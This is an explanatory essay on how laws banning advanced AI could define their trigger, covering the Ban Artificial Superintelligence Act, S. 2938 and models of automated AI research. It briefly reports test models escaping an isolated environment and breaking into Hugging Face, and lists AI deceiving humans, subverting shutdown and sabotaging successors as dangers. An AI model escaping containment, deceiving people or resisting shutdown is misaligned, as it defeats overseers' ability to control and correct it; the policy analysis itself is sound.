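# Writing the trigger for a legal ban on advanced AI: automated AI research or automation of most professional work

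## What a ban's trigger does, and what the proposed laws say

Bills and campaigns from 2025 and 2026 propose banning some kinds of artificial intelligence (AI) outright, usually superintelligence, which is AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most or all domains. In October 2025 a public Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing it. A Change.org petition supporting the statement, *Stand with Nobel Laureates and ex-Military Calling to Ban AI Superintelligence*, has more than 800 signatories, including Nobel laureates, former American military leaders, and Prince Harry and Meghan Markle. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, introduced a federal bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate, H.R. 10538 in the House). In Britain the campaign group ControlAI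 drafted an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the MP Alex Sobel introduced in Parliament.

A criminal statute has to define superintelligence more precisely than a petition does. The Change.org petition describes it as "AI systems smarter than humans", and people can sign without agreeing on which systems that covers. Under a criminal statute, a company has to know in advance whether its next project is lawful, and a court has to decide afterwards whether it was. The word alone is a poor guide to what a law covers, especially in Washington. President Donald Trump announced in September 2026 that government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as Common Dreams reported in *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

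Drafters of a ban therefore have to choose a trigger, which is the fact that brings a system or activity under the ban. On a motorway with a 70 mph limit, the trigger is a speed above 70. The rest of the rule is the forbidden act (driving), the state of mind the offence requires (for speeding, usually none) and the penalty. An AI ban has the same parts, and two bills with the same trigger can differ greatly in strength if one forbids only selling a system and the other forbids owning it.

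### Two errors, and what they cost

A trigger can fail by leaving out a dangerous system (a missed system) or by covering an ordinary one (a wrongly caught system). Suppose a law bans every model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. If a developer with better methods reaches the same dangerous abilities with 6 × 10^25 operations, the law misses that system. The law would also wrongly catch a weather institute's model that used 2 × 10^26 operations in training but can only forecast storms.

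Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. A lower threshold misses fewer dangerous systems and catches more harmless ones. Only a better choice of fact, one that tracks danger more closely, reduces both at once. How far a legislature should lean towards one error depends on what each costs, and simple arithmetic shows how. Let p be the probability that a system which meets the trigger is in truth dangerous, M the cost of leaving a dangerous system legal, and W the cost of banning a harmless one. Banning the system is worthwhile on average when pM exceeds (1 − p)W, which is the same as

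p > W / (M + W).

If M is a hundred times W, the break-even probability is 1/101, or just under one per cent. A legislator who accepts that ratio should tolerate a trigger that bans up to a hundred harmless systems for every dangerous one. If M is only three times W, the break-even probability rises to 25 per cent, and the same trigger looks far too broad.

Much of the disagreement over the American bill is about the values of M, W and p. In a call with reporters, Sanders compared the danger to the Chernobyl nuclear disaster and a global pandemic, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). On the same call, Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI systems and said he hopes for "medical breakthroughs" from the technology, thereby acknowledging that W is above zero. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely will set p near zero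 and believe the bill wrongly catches almost every system it covers.

The formula leaves out a practical requirement, which is that someone must be able to find out whether the triggering fact is true early enough to act on it. A trigger that perfectly separated dangerous systems from harmless ones, but only in hindsight, would be a good basis for punishing violations but would do little to prevent them.

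### Inputs, capabilities, outcomes and conduct

The facts that a legislature might choose fall into four kinds.

An input trigger depends on what goes into a system. The usual input is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Reaching 10^26 operations would take about eleven and a half days of uninterrupted work by 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, uses that figure to define which developers owe duties to the government. A bill that Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026 targets an earlier input, data centres. It would put a moratorium on building new ones until Congress passes a law to safeguard the public from AI's dangers. Developers can calculate inputs before they begin, but inputs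 don't measure the finished system, which is the source of the danger.

A capability trigger, such as "able to give real help to a person designing a nerve agent", depends on what a system can do, whether or not anyone has yet used it that way. Capability is closer to the danger than compute is, but someone has to test for it, and the result depends partly on how they test. Elicitation is the effort put into drawing out a model's best performance. A model that fails a programming task at the first attempt may pass if testers allow it ten. The result also depends heavily on the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and the ability to run many copies. A model that can only talk about a faulty program may be able to repair it once a scaffold lets it open the files and run the tests. For long pieces of work, researchers often report a time horizon, which is the length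 of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

An outcome trigger depends on harm that has already happened. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as MeriTalk recounted in *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). That event would have triggered a law banning any system that had broken into an outside company's computers. Few people would argue over whether a break-in had occurred, but the ban would have begun only afterwards, which is too late for a harm as large as the ones Sanders describes.

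A conduct trigger depends on what people do. A law might forbid a company from having AI agents design and train its next model with no person approving the steps. The prosecutor would then have to prove how the company ran its project, regardless of what the resulting model could do. Legislators can also combine kinds of trigger. "No one may fund a system that can do X" combines conduct, in this case funding, with a capability. The most natural way to limit the reach of a broad capability trigger is to attach it to narrow conduct.

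In November 2026, Del Schlangen criticized the Sanders–Casar bill's trigger in Reason, a libertarian magazine, objecting that the bill appears to ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. That description of the bill is accurate. Whether this is a fault depends on whether a country could suffer the harm once and then legislate against it. The sponsors base their whole case on the claim that it could not.

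Two capability triggers are the main candidates for a line drawn short of superintelligence. One is AI research automation, in which AI systems design, run and interpret the experiments that produce better AI. The phrase can refer to the share of the work that AI does or to the resulting speed-up, and the two can differ widely. If AI instantly finishes work that used to take 80 per cent of a research project's hours, the share automated is 80 per cent, but the project runs at most five times as fast because the remaining fifth takes as long as before. If AI builds better AI, which in turn builds better AI, with little human work involved, the process is called recursive self-improvement (RSI).

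The other candidate trigger is the automation of most medium-duration cognitive work. This working label covers professional tasks done at a computer that take a skilled person about a day to a few weeks, such as preparing a company's annual accounts or drafting a long contract.

### S. 5493: three prohibitions with three triggers

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would impose three restrictions, each with its own trigger: a permanent ban on superintelligence, a ban on systems with certain traits that might lead to it, and a temporary pause on advanced AI development.

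The bill defines superintelligence by two tests and would make any system that meets either one illegal. The sponsors' release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or one that has "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government". The Associated Press, which received the bill before other outlets, gave slightly more detail on the second test in a report that the Los Angeles Times ran as *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). It said the system must be able both to plan and to carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

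A system has to meet only one of the tests, so each covers systems that the other would miss. A system with extraordinary skill in hacking and persuasion might meet the disempowerment test but be mediocre in most other fields. A system that outperformed people in law, medicine and engineering might meet the cognitive test even if nobody could describe how it would overthrow anything. Both tests are capability triggers, so neither depends on the system having done harm or on its owner intending any.

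The ban on precursors reaches much further down. S. 5493 defines a superintelligence precursor characteristic as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six, according to Reason. A system that displays even one is illegal. Press accounts quote or paraphrase five of them:

- the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate the process of artificial intelligence research and development", which stands first in the list;
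- the capacity to get round restrictions and hack into computers;
- the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- the capacity to deceive humans;
- the capacity of a system to modify its own functions.

Reason reported the wording of the research trait and the inclusion of the hacking trait, and Roll Call reported the other three. On 3 September the sponsors named the ability to subvert shutdown commands as a separate ground for the ban, and on 23 September they said a new federal department would supervise the removal of that ability.

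The research trait matters most for choosing between the two candidate lines, because it is one of them and is already written into a bill. The drafters joined the two senses of AI research automation with an "or", so a system would fall under the ban on either ground. "Automate" refers naturally to the share of the work that AI does, and "greatly accelerate" to the resulting speed-up. Casar's own description is narrower. In the release of 23 September he spoke of "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans", which suggests replacement of the researchers and leaves out a tool that makes human researchers much faster. According to Common Dreams, he also told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, but Reason points out that the term appears only once in the bill and is not defined. The research trait also does not require a loop, since a system that greatly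 sped up one round of research and played no part in the next would still have the trait.

"Could lead to" sets a low probability threshold. In the break-even formula, the sponsors have chosen to act at a small p, which is coherent if M is as large as they believe. The broader the listed traits are, the more systems the ban will wrongly catch. A poker program that bluffs its opponents deceives humans in the ordinary sense, yet few people would expect it to lead to superintelligence. The statute can exclude such programs only through a qualifying phrase or through a reading in which "could lead to" limits each item on the list. Under that reading, the ban doesn't cover the poker program, but prosecutors must prove how a system's trait could lead to superintelligence. If the list stands by itself, they have less to prove and the ban covers more systems.

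The forbidden acts are as broad as the traits. No person may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with a precursor characteristic, whether the deployment is internal or external. The ban therefore covers the laboratory that develops the model, its investors, and anyone who holds a copy of the finished model, even if they had no hand in making it. Including internal deployment may matter most for AI research automation, because a company can speed up its research by running a model on its own machines to help build the successor, without ever selling it. A law limited to public release would not cover that use.

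The temporary pause covers the development of "advanced" AI and lasts until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence is running and has issued its rules. Neither *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary published by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, nor the 23 September release gives a numerical threshold for "advanced". Casar has said that the pause would not cover all AI systems, which is consistent with a threshold near the frontier. The pause would affect developers earlier than the rest of the bill, since it would stop work on systems that nobody claims are superintelligent and that might have none of the listed traits.

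A licensing regime would follow the pause. Firms would submit plans to the department before development and obtain final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence that already existed. A board of outside experts would advise the department. The bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, coordinate with allies and use export controls.

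Individuals who broke the prohibitions, or tried to evade them, would face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". According to MeriTalk, this legal action forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, according to Reason. In criminal law, recklessness roughly means knowing of a serious risk and taking it anyway. Including recklessness matters particularly when the trigger is a capability, because developers seldom know for certain what a model will be able to do until training has finished. If the law punished only intentional violations, prosecutors would often be unable to prove one. Under a recklessness standard, a developer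 who had good grounds to expect a banned trait and trained the model anyway could go to prison.

### How the definition moved between 3 and 23 September

Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. Some press reports, including MeriTalk's, date the introduction to 3 September, but the sponsors' release from that day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes the legislation as "forthcoming". The sponsors' public description of superintelligence changed between the two dates.

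The 3 September summary covered systems able to "match or exceed" people in cognitive work across "a broad range of domains or tasks". By 23 September, the wording had changed to "exceeds" and "most domains". Each change narrows the ban, and together they narrow it more than either would alone.

In an imaginary test, experts divide human cognitive work into 100 domains and compare a system with people in each. The system exceeds people in 40 domains, matches them in 20 and falls short in the other 40. Under the earlier wording, of 3 September, matching is enough, so 60 domains count. That is a broad range on any ordinary reading, and the system would be banned. Under the wording of three weeks later, only the 40 domains in which the system exceeds people count, which is less than a majority, so the system falls outside the definition.

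One kind of system covered by the earlier definition but not the later one performs about as well as people in nearly every domain and surpasses them in few. Many people would call this artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Roll Call describes as a theoretical AI equal to human reasoning, with superintelligence a step beyond it. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its model Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, as Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If Brockman was right, a newly released product was arguably superintelligence under the sponsors' first definition.

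An uneven system also falls in the gap. It far surpasses people in mathematics, programming, translation and a few dozen other fields but is weak in the rest. A court could well find that its strengths span a broad range of domains but not most domains. This case is realistic because current AI has tended to develop unevenly. A system that only equals people across such a cluster of fields is in the gap too, on both counts.

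Automation of medium-duration cognitive work also falls largely into this space. A system that could do most professional desk work as well as the people who now do it would match human performance across a wide field, but not necessarily exceed it. The 3 September wording would probably have banned such a system as superintelligence, but under the 23 September wording its developer could argue that matching human performance is lawful.

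The precursor list covers much of what the definition of superintelligence leaves out. AI research is mostly professional desk work, so a system that matched skilled people at most such work could very likely automate a large share of AI research. It would then have the research trait on the list, even if it didn't meet the definition of superintelligence. A broadly capable system would escape both provisions only if it were poor at AI research and had none of the other five traits, which is conceivable but seems unlikely.

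The later release's definition also omits the September summary's words covering a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the relevant capabilities. A bare model might fall short of the line but cross it after an engineer spends an afternoon adding a scaffold that connects it to tools. The omitted phrase would make the developer responsible for that foreseeable modification. Without it, the developer can argue that the model as built was legal. In the disempowerment test, "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" became "overthrowing the federal government", and destroying humanity was added alongside disempowering it. A system that could corrode public institutions through mass deception, but not bring down the government, fits the earlier phrase better than the later one.

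In the release of 23 September, the sponsors gave no reason for the changes. The changes keep the word "superintelligence" closer to its usual meaning and leave the precursor list to cover systems nearer to those on the market.

### What the bill shares with S. 2938

Much of the vocabulary dated from a year earlier, when Hawley and Blumenthal defined artificial superintelligence in S. 2938 on 29 September 2025. Their definition covers AI that exhibits, "or can easily be modified to exhibit", all three of these characteristics. The AI can operate autonomously and effectively for long periods in open-ended environments while pursuing broad objectives. It can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across most domains or tasks". It also has the potential to "independently modify or enhance its own functions" in ways that could plausibly defeat human control.

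The Sanders–Casar summary of 3 September resembles the definition in S. 2938 too closely for chance. It has the same words about easy modification and the same "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", with "most" loosened to "a broad range of". The larger difference is that S. 2938, from 2025, requires a system to have all three characteristics, while Sanders and Casar made cognitive performance sufficient by itself. Under S. 2938, a brilliant system that worked only in short bursts, or one that could never alter itself, would fall outside the definition. In the bill Sanders and Casar introduced in 2026, a system's ability to modify its own functions is one of six precursors, and is also sufficient by itself for prohibition.

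The imaginary system that outperforms humans in 40 of 100 domains and equals them in 20 meets the cognitive part of the S. 2938 definition, because matching humans counts and 60 of 100 domains is most of them. It is superintelligence under that bill only if it also works autonomously for long stretches and might be able to rewrite itself.

S. 2938 uses that definition to set research questions for the Department of Energy, not to make anything illegal. The department would run a testing programme for advanced systems, help Congress determine whether controlled systems might reach superintelligence, and prepare options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization". The input trigger creates the legal duties. A developer of a system trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in the programme and hand over code, training data and model weights (the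 adjustable numbers that training produces) on request. Nobody could deploy such a system commercially without complying, and a violation would cost at least $1 million a day.

Two details of that scheme bear on any later ban. First, S. 2938 counts as deployment only a release, a sale or other access "outside the custody of the developer". A company that used a new model only to speed up its own research would not be deploying it under that definition, whereas the Sanders–Casar bill covers such use by referring to internal deployment. Second, the Secretary of Energy may propose a new definition of an advanced system to replace the figure of 10^26, but the change takes effect only after Congress passes a joint resolution and it becomes law, which can take years. The drafters evidently expected the figure to become outdated, since they also called for strategies to keep pace with "improvements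 in algorithmic efficiency", meaning methods that get the same performance from less compute.

Both American bills address AI research automation. S. 2938 lists "automated AI development capabilities," along with self-replication and scheming, among the matters the Secretary must report on to Congress. S. 5493 makes the same capacity a ground for up to 20 years in prison.

| | S. 5493, sponsors' summary of 3 September 2026 | S. 5493, sponsors' release of 23 September 2026 | S. 2938, introduced 29 September 2025 |
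|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive test for superintelligence | "Match or exceed" humans across "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "Exceeds" humans across "most domains" | "Match or exceed" humans "across most domains or tasks" |
| Other tests | Able to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity | Able to destroy or disempower humanity | Long autonomous operation; potential to modify itself beyond human control |
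| How the tests combine | Either is enough | Either is enough | All are necessary |
| Systems that could "easily be modified" to qualify | Included | Not mentioned | Included |
| Trigger for the main legal duty | Capability | Capability | Input: more than 10^26 operations in training |
| Consequence | Ban on development and deployment | Ban on development and deployment | Compulsory testing; no deployment without it |
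| Maximum or minimum penalty | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution of the company | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution of the company | Fine of at least $1 million a day |

None of the three definitions specifies which humans the AI should be compared with. An AI might outperform an average adult in most domains and still perform worse than a specialist in each, so the choice of comparison group could move the threshold more than the change from "match or exceed" to "exceeds" did.

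### The bills after the November 2026 elections

S. 5493 was unlikely to pass in the Congress that received it. The Associated Press gave it long odds in September, with Republicans in control of both chambers and lawmakers unable to agree even on milder rules. Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that week that his government would "only encourage superintelligence". Some people in the industry endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke for himself. Other advocates of regulation were more cautious. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but that "a more measured approach is necessary".

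At the bill's launch, Sanders and Casar argued that it should be a top priority for Democrats if the party retook the House and Senate in the midterm elections. In mid-November, after the elections, it was still only a proposal. The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Bills that have not become law by then, including S. 2938, will lapse, so any sponsor who wants a ban will have to introduce a new bill.

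Casar has indicated that his next bill may be smaller. Reason reported that he posted "Ban RSI" on X in early November and, in an interview released on 11 November, proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (RSI) for the new Congress, which he thought might win Republican votes. Asked how such a ban would work, he referred to the September bill. The closest that bill comes to an operative definition is the research trait listed first among its precursors.

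## The case for a trigger on automated AI research

The argument for banning automated AI research is mostly about speed. Evaluators need time to test a model, agencies need longer to write a rule, and Congress can take years to pass a statute. Those delays are manageable while people do most of the work of building each new generation of AI. If AI systems did that work, new generations might arrive faster than anyone could examine them, and a law that applied only once superintelligence existed would probably come too late. Supporters of this trigger therefore want the law to stop automated AI research before it produces superintelligence.

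Eth and Davidson made the case in detail in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They worry that safeguards suited to one level of technology could become inadequate within months, even without a sudden leap in ability, because ordinary improvements would keep feeding into the next round of research. They add that most proposals for governing AI rely on tracking computer hardware. If software improved quickly on chips that a company already owned, a limit on training compute would soon be out of date.

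Some people in the industry share the worry. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that forthcoming models could automate AI research and that humanity might lose control over unconstrained self-improvement.

The trigger also looks narrow. Forethought estimates that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people do some kind of research on AI software, but the vast majority don't work on advancing the most capable systems. A law aimed at the few laboratories that do this work could leave a hospital or an accountancy firm free to use AI as it likes. The harm done by banning something harmless, W in the break-even formula, would then be small. That holds only if the law bans the research and leaves the model legal.

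### How AI research could speed itself up

Forethought modeled what better software could do alone, with hardware held fixed. Software means everything except the chips, including model design, training method, data and scaffold. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who then look for the next improvement. But each improvement is harder to find than the last, because researchers make the easy ones first.

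A toy example in the paper shows how the two forces compete. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers, the two researchers take three months to write them. If the one after that needs 18, four researchers take four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

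Now suppose the second doubling needs only three papers, and the number needed keeps growing by half each time. Two researchers finish the three papers in a month and a half, and every later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. In theory, infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. Physical limits would eventually stop real progress, but it could become very fast first.

Everything depends on whether each doubling needs more or less than twice the research of the previous one. Forethought captures this in a number r, which is how many times software quality doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If S is software quality and R is cumulative research, S grows in proportion to R^r. To double S, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. The AI workforce has meanwhile doubled. The time for each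 doubling, relative to the one before, is therefore

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

At r = 1 this equals 1, and software doubles at a steady pace. If r is below 1, progress gradually slows, and if r is above 1, it accelerates. The table shows the effect if the first doubling takes 30 days.

| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for five doublings (a 32-fold improvement) |
|---|---|---|
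| 0.5 | 2.00 | 930 days |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 296 days |
| 1 | 1.00 | 150 days |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 121 days |
| 2 | 0.71 | 84 days |
| 3 | 0.63 | 73 days |

The starting figure of 30 days is a guess. In 2025 Forethought estimated that software efficiency doubles about every six months, and that fully automating AI research might cut this to a month or two. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so a company could use its training chips to run perhaps millions of copies. But the first systems that can do all the research might be very inefficient. If each needed thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million of them would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

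The table also shows that the argument about oversight doesn't depend on r exceeding 1. At r = 0.7, progress is slowing, but software still improves about thirtyfold in ten months. Forethought compares that, very roughly, with a year's improvement in leading AI systems in 2025, which growing hardware and spending also helped drive. But the thirtyfold improvement would start from systems that could already do all AI research. At r = 0.5, the argument is much weaker because the same improvement takes two and a half years, which would give regulators time to react.

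Forethought drew most of its estimates of r from work by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. For image recognition, Epoch's central estimate was 1.4, with a 5th-to-95th-percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates in other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems. Forethought's own rough calculation for algorithms in general gave about 4, which it advises readers to treat very sceptically.

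These figures measure efficiency at fixed tasks. They leave out new abilities and gains from work done after the main training run, such as better scaffolds. Forethought thinks each omission could justify raising r, perhaps by as much as a factor of two, and its best guess for r is about 1 to 4. These adjustments are judgements, as is using the number of researchers in a field as a proxy for the amount of research done. The model also leaves out duplicated effort, although a million AI researchers working at once might well repeat one another's work.

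### Would chips or training time stop the loop?

All those estimates of r come from a period when computing power was growing quickly. Perhaps researchers found better algorithms because they could run more and larger experiments every year. If so, progress on a fixed stock of chips would be slower than the historical record suggests.

Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers with plenty of time could check every experiment for bugs before it ran and stop it as soon as the answer was clear. Forethought still lowers its best guess for r to between 0.5 and 2 because of the objection. In the table, that range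 corresponds to between 930 and 84 days, so the evidence doesn't settle whether the loop would accelerate or fade.

Later work hasn't filled this gap in the evidence. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing power for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs. Experiments on that scale are an obvious potential bottleneck. The paper also reports that an attempt to measure how far researchers' labour can substitute for experimental computing power was inconclusive.

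Training time is a separate difficulty, because the main training run of a frontier model can take months and the feedback loop can't run faster than its slowest step. Forethought argues that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten runs. If training became 30 times more efficient, a developer could cut a two-month run to a third of its length and still train a system with ten times the effective resources. Between these runs, developers could keep improving scaffolds and doing shorter rounds of training. Forethought concludes that training time would more likely delay an intelligence explosion than prevent one, though it accepts that these workarounds might fail.

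Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is strong enough already. They use the term self-sustaining acceleration for AI progress that keeps speeding up even when human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing. In their model, three quantities multiplied together must exceed 1:

- the growth in algorithmic efficiency that a given growth in research effort yields;
- the growth in effective research effort that a given growth in AI capabilities yields;
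- the growth in capabilities that a given growth in algorithmic efficiency yields.

Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another changes by one per cent. The first is nearly the same as Forethought's r. Forethought can ignore the other two because it assumes that AI already does all the research, so doubling the software's efficiency doubles the workforce. While people still do part of the work, better AI raises total research effort by less, and the loop is weaker.

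Cunningham and colleagues measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many AI tests. They calculate that the loop sustains itself if each additional point on the index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain per point has been 9 per cent since companies launched AI agents that write code. Over ten points, research would become about 2.4 times as productive at 9 per cent per point, compared with four times at 15 per cent.

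They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It relies on reported gains among AI engineers, and the calibration omits the slower loop in which AI earns money that pays for more chips. They also find that the gain per point has been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their result is evidence against the claim that a runaway process had begun by September 2026. It is weaker evidence against a preventive ban, because supporters want the law in force before such a process begins.

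Cunningham and colleagues make another point that is harder for those supporters to answer, which is that AI might become much better at improving AI algorithms without becoming much better at anything else. They find this plausible because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation tasks, while a shortage of data could hold back practical abilities in other areas. A system could then automate AI research without becoming more able to disempower humanity, and a ban would wrongly apply to it. They accept that narrow progress might extend to mathematics and programming generally, where answers are easy to check, and might spill over into other fields. Success at breaking into computers is also easy to check, so at least one dangerous ability might improve early.

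### "Automate" and "accelerate" are different triggers

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI research to advance in bursts, with AI speeding up some parts of the work and progress then stalling on the parts it can't speed up. For instance, if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, better engineering can at most double that use. For the same reason, a ban on systems that "automate" AI research would cover different systems from a ban on those that "greatly accelerate" it. S. 5493's research trait uses both verbs.

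Let f be the share of a research project's time that AI takes over, and s the number of times faster AI does that part. The whole project then speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, limits how much AI can speed up a project while people still do part of the work. If AI takes over half the work, the project can run at most twice as fast, even if AI finishes its half instantly. If AI takes over 90 per cent, the limit is ten times as fast, but if AI does its part ten times faster than people did, the project runs only 5.3 times as fast. At 99 per cent and the same AI speed, it runs 9.2 times as fast. The last few per cent of human work therefore slow progress much more than their share of the work suggests.

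A law that banned automating "most" AI research would apply once AI did more than half the work, when research might still be less than twice as fast. A law that banned a fivefold speed-up would apply only once AI did at least 80% of the work, or about 89% if it did its share ten times faster than people. Either condition can also hold without the other. If AI did all the research at the same pace as the people it replaced, research would be no faster. If human researchers kept every task but used an AI assistant to work three times faster, research would speed up without AI having taken over any of it.

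"Share of the work" is ambiguous as well. Suppose that in a 100-day project, people work for 60 days and wait for experiments to run on the company's chips for the other 40. If AI does all the people's work, it has automated 100 per cent of the human labour but only 60 per cent of the project's time, and the project can run at most two and a half times as fast. A company could truthfully report either percentage, so the statute's drafters would have to specify which one counts.

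A speed-up trigger is closer to what the law's supporters fear, but it needs a baseline and a way to separate AI's contribution from other causes. In early November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to the use of AI in research, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). If AI accounts for slightly more than half of a doubling, AI alone speeds up progress by a little over 1.5 times. The article says lawyers could argue over whether even a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but notes that "automate" has no such qualifier.

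Forethought's proposal is one model for a speed-up threshold. Companies would commit not to develop systems that would push AI software progress across the whole field past a chosen pace, such as five times the recent pace, unless they had specific precautions in place. These might include security strong enough to resist hackers working for a state, monitoring to stop a misaligned AI from sabotaging its successors, and approval by an outside body for the most important decisions. To see the threshold coming, companies would measure software progress, test each new system on research tasks, and track how much AI raises their own staff's output.

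This is sensible as a voluntary commitment, but two of its features would cause trouble in a criminal statute. First, it measures the pace of the whole field, so a company's liability could depend on what its rivals were doing. Second, it compares that pace with a "recent" one, so the baseline changes over time. If software progress became four times faster every year, it would never reach five times the previous year's pace, even though after three years it would be 64 times faster than at the start. A statute could avoid both problems by measuring each company's own progress against a fixed year.

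### Banning the capacity or banning the practice

Cunningham and colleagues say that AI research is automatable when AI can autonomously make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost. They add that "automatability does not imply automation", since slow-changing companies or regulation might keep people doing the research. A legislature can therefore ban systems that can automate AI research, as the research trait in S. 5493 does, or ban letting AI run AI research.

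The best reason to ban the capacity is that a company, or a thief who had copied the model, could start using it at any time. If the feedback is as fast as the upper part of Forethought's range implies, a regulator might have only weeks between the first use and a much more powerful system. A ban on the practice depends on finding out what happens inside a private laboratory, where the people best placed to notice a violation work for the company that profits from it.

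However, this trigger is attractive because it would affect only a few laboratories, and that is mostly untrue if the law bans the capacity to automate AI research rather than the practice. AI research requires skills such as writing software, finding faults in it, designing experiments and interpreting the results, and drug companies and engineering firms buy AI for the same skills. A model good enough to replace AI researchers would be valuable to these companies too, and a law like S. 5493, which covers possession, would deny it to them.

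Under a ban on the practice of automated AI research, a bank could lawfully use a model to write payment software. The model's developer would commit an offence by setting 10,000 copies of it to design and train the next model without people directing the work. Ordinary customers would lose nothing, so W is much smaller under this rule, but violations are more likely to be missed.

Such a rule also has to specify how much human direction is enough. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on the ways AI could cause a civilisational catastrophe, notes that recursive improvement need not involve one AI rewriting itself, and can take place in an arrangement of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers. A clause about programs that modify their own code would miss a laboratory organised like that. The paper reserves the term "autonomous recursive self-improvement" for cases in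 which AI does much of the work of generating, evaluating and implementing successive improvements "with limited human direction". It requires anyone using the term to specify how much humans are involved and at what stages of the process.

Which parts of AI research people control may matter as much as how much of it they do. Suppose AI agents at one laboratory propose 500 experiments a day and one employee approves them all. At a second laboratory, people choose the research questions and decide which changes go into the next model, while AI does everything in between. The second laboratory might record fewer human approvals and still be under much firmer human direction. A good clause would name the decisions that people have to make, such as starting a large training run or using a new model for research.

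A legislature could also use both ideas. It could require a licence for any model that can run AI research, and reserve prison for people who let such a model do so without the required human decisions. The model would remain available under supervision, and regulators would know which laboratories to inspect.

### The narrow ban on recursive self-improvement

Two House Democrats have proposed something narrower than a ban on superintelligence. One of them, Ro Khanna of California, announced plans in September 2026 for a Human Control Over AI Act. The bill would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and add criminal penalties, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), which cites CNBC. *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (Common Dreams, 2026) described the ban as temporary and as part of a wider bill to regulate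 the industry. A temporary ban does less harm if it turns out to be mistaken, but the statute must define both self-improving AI and the safeguards that would end the ban.

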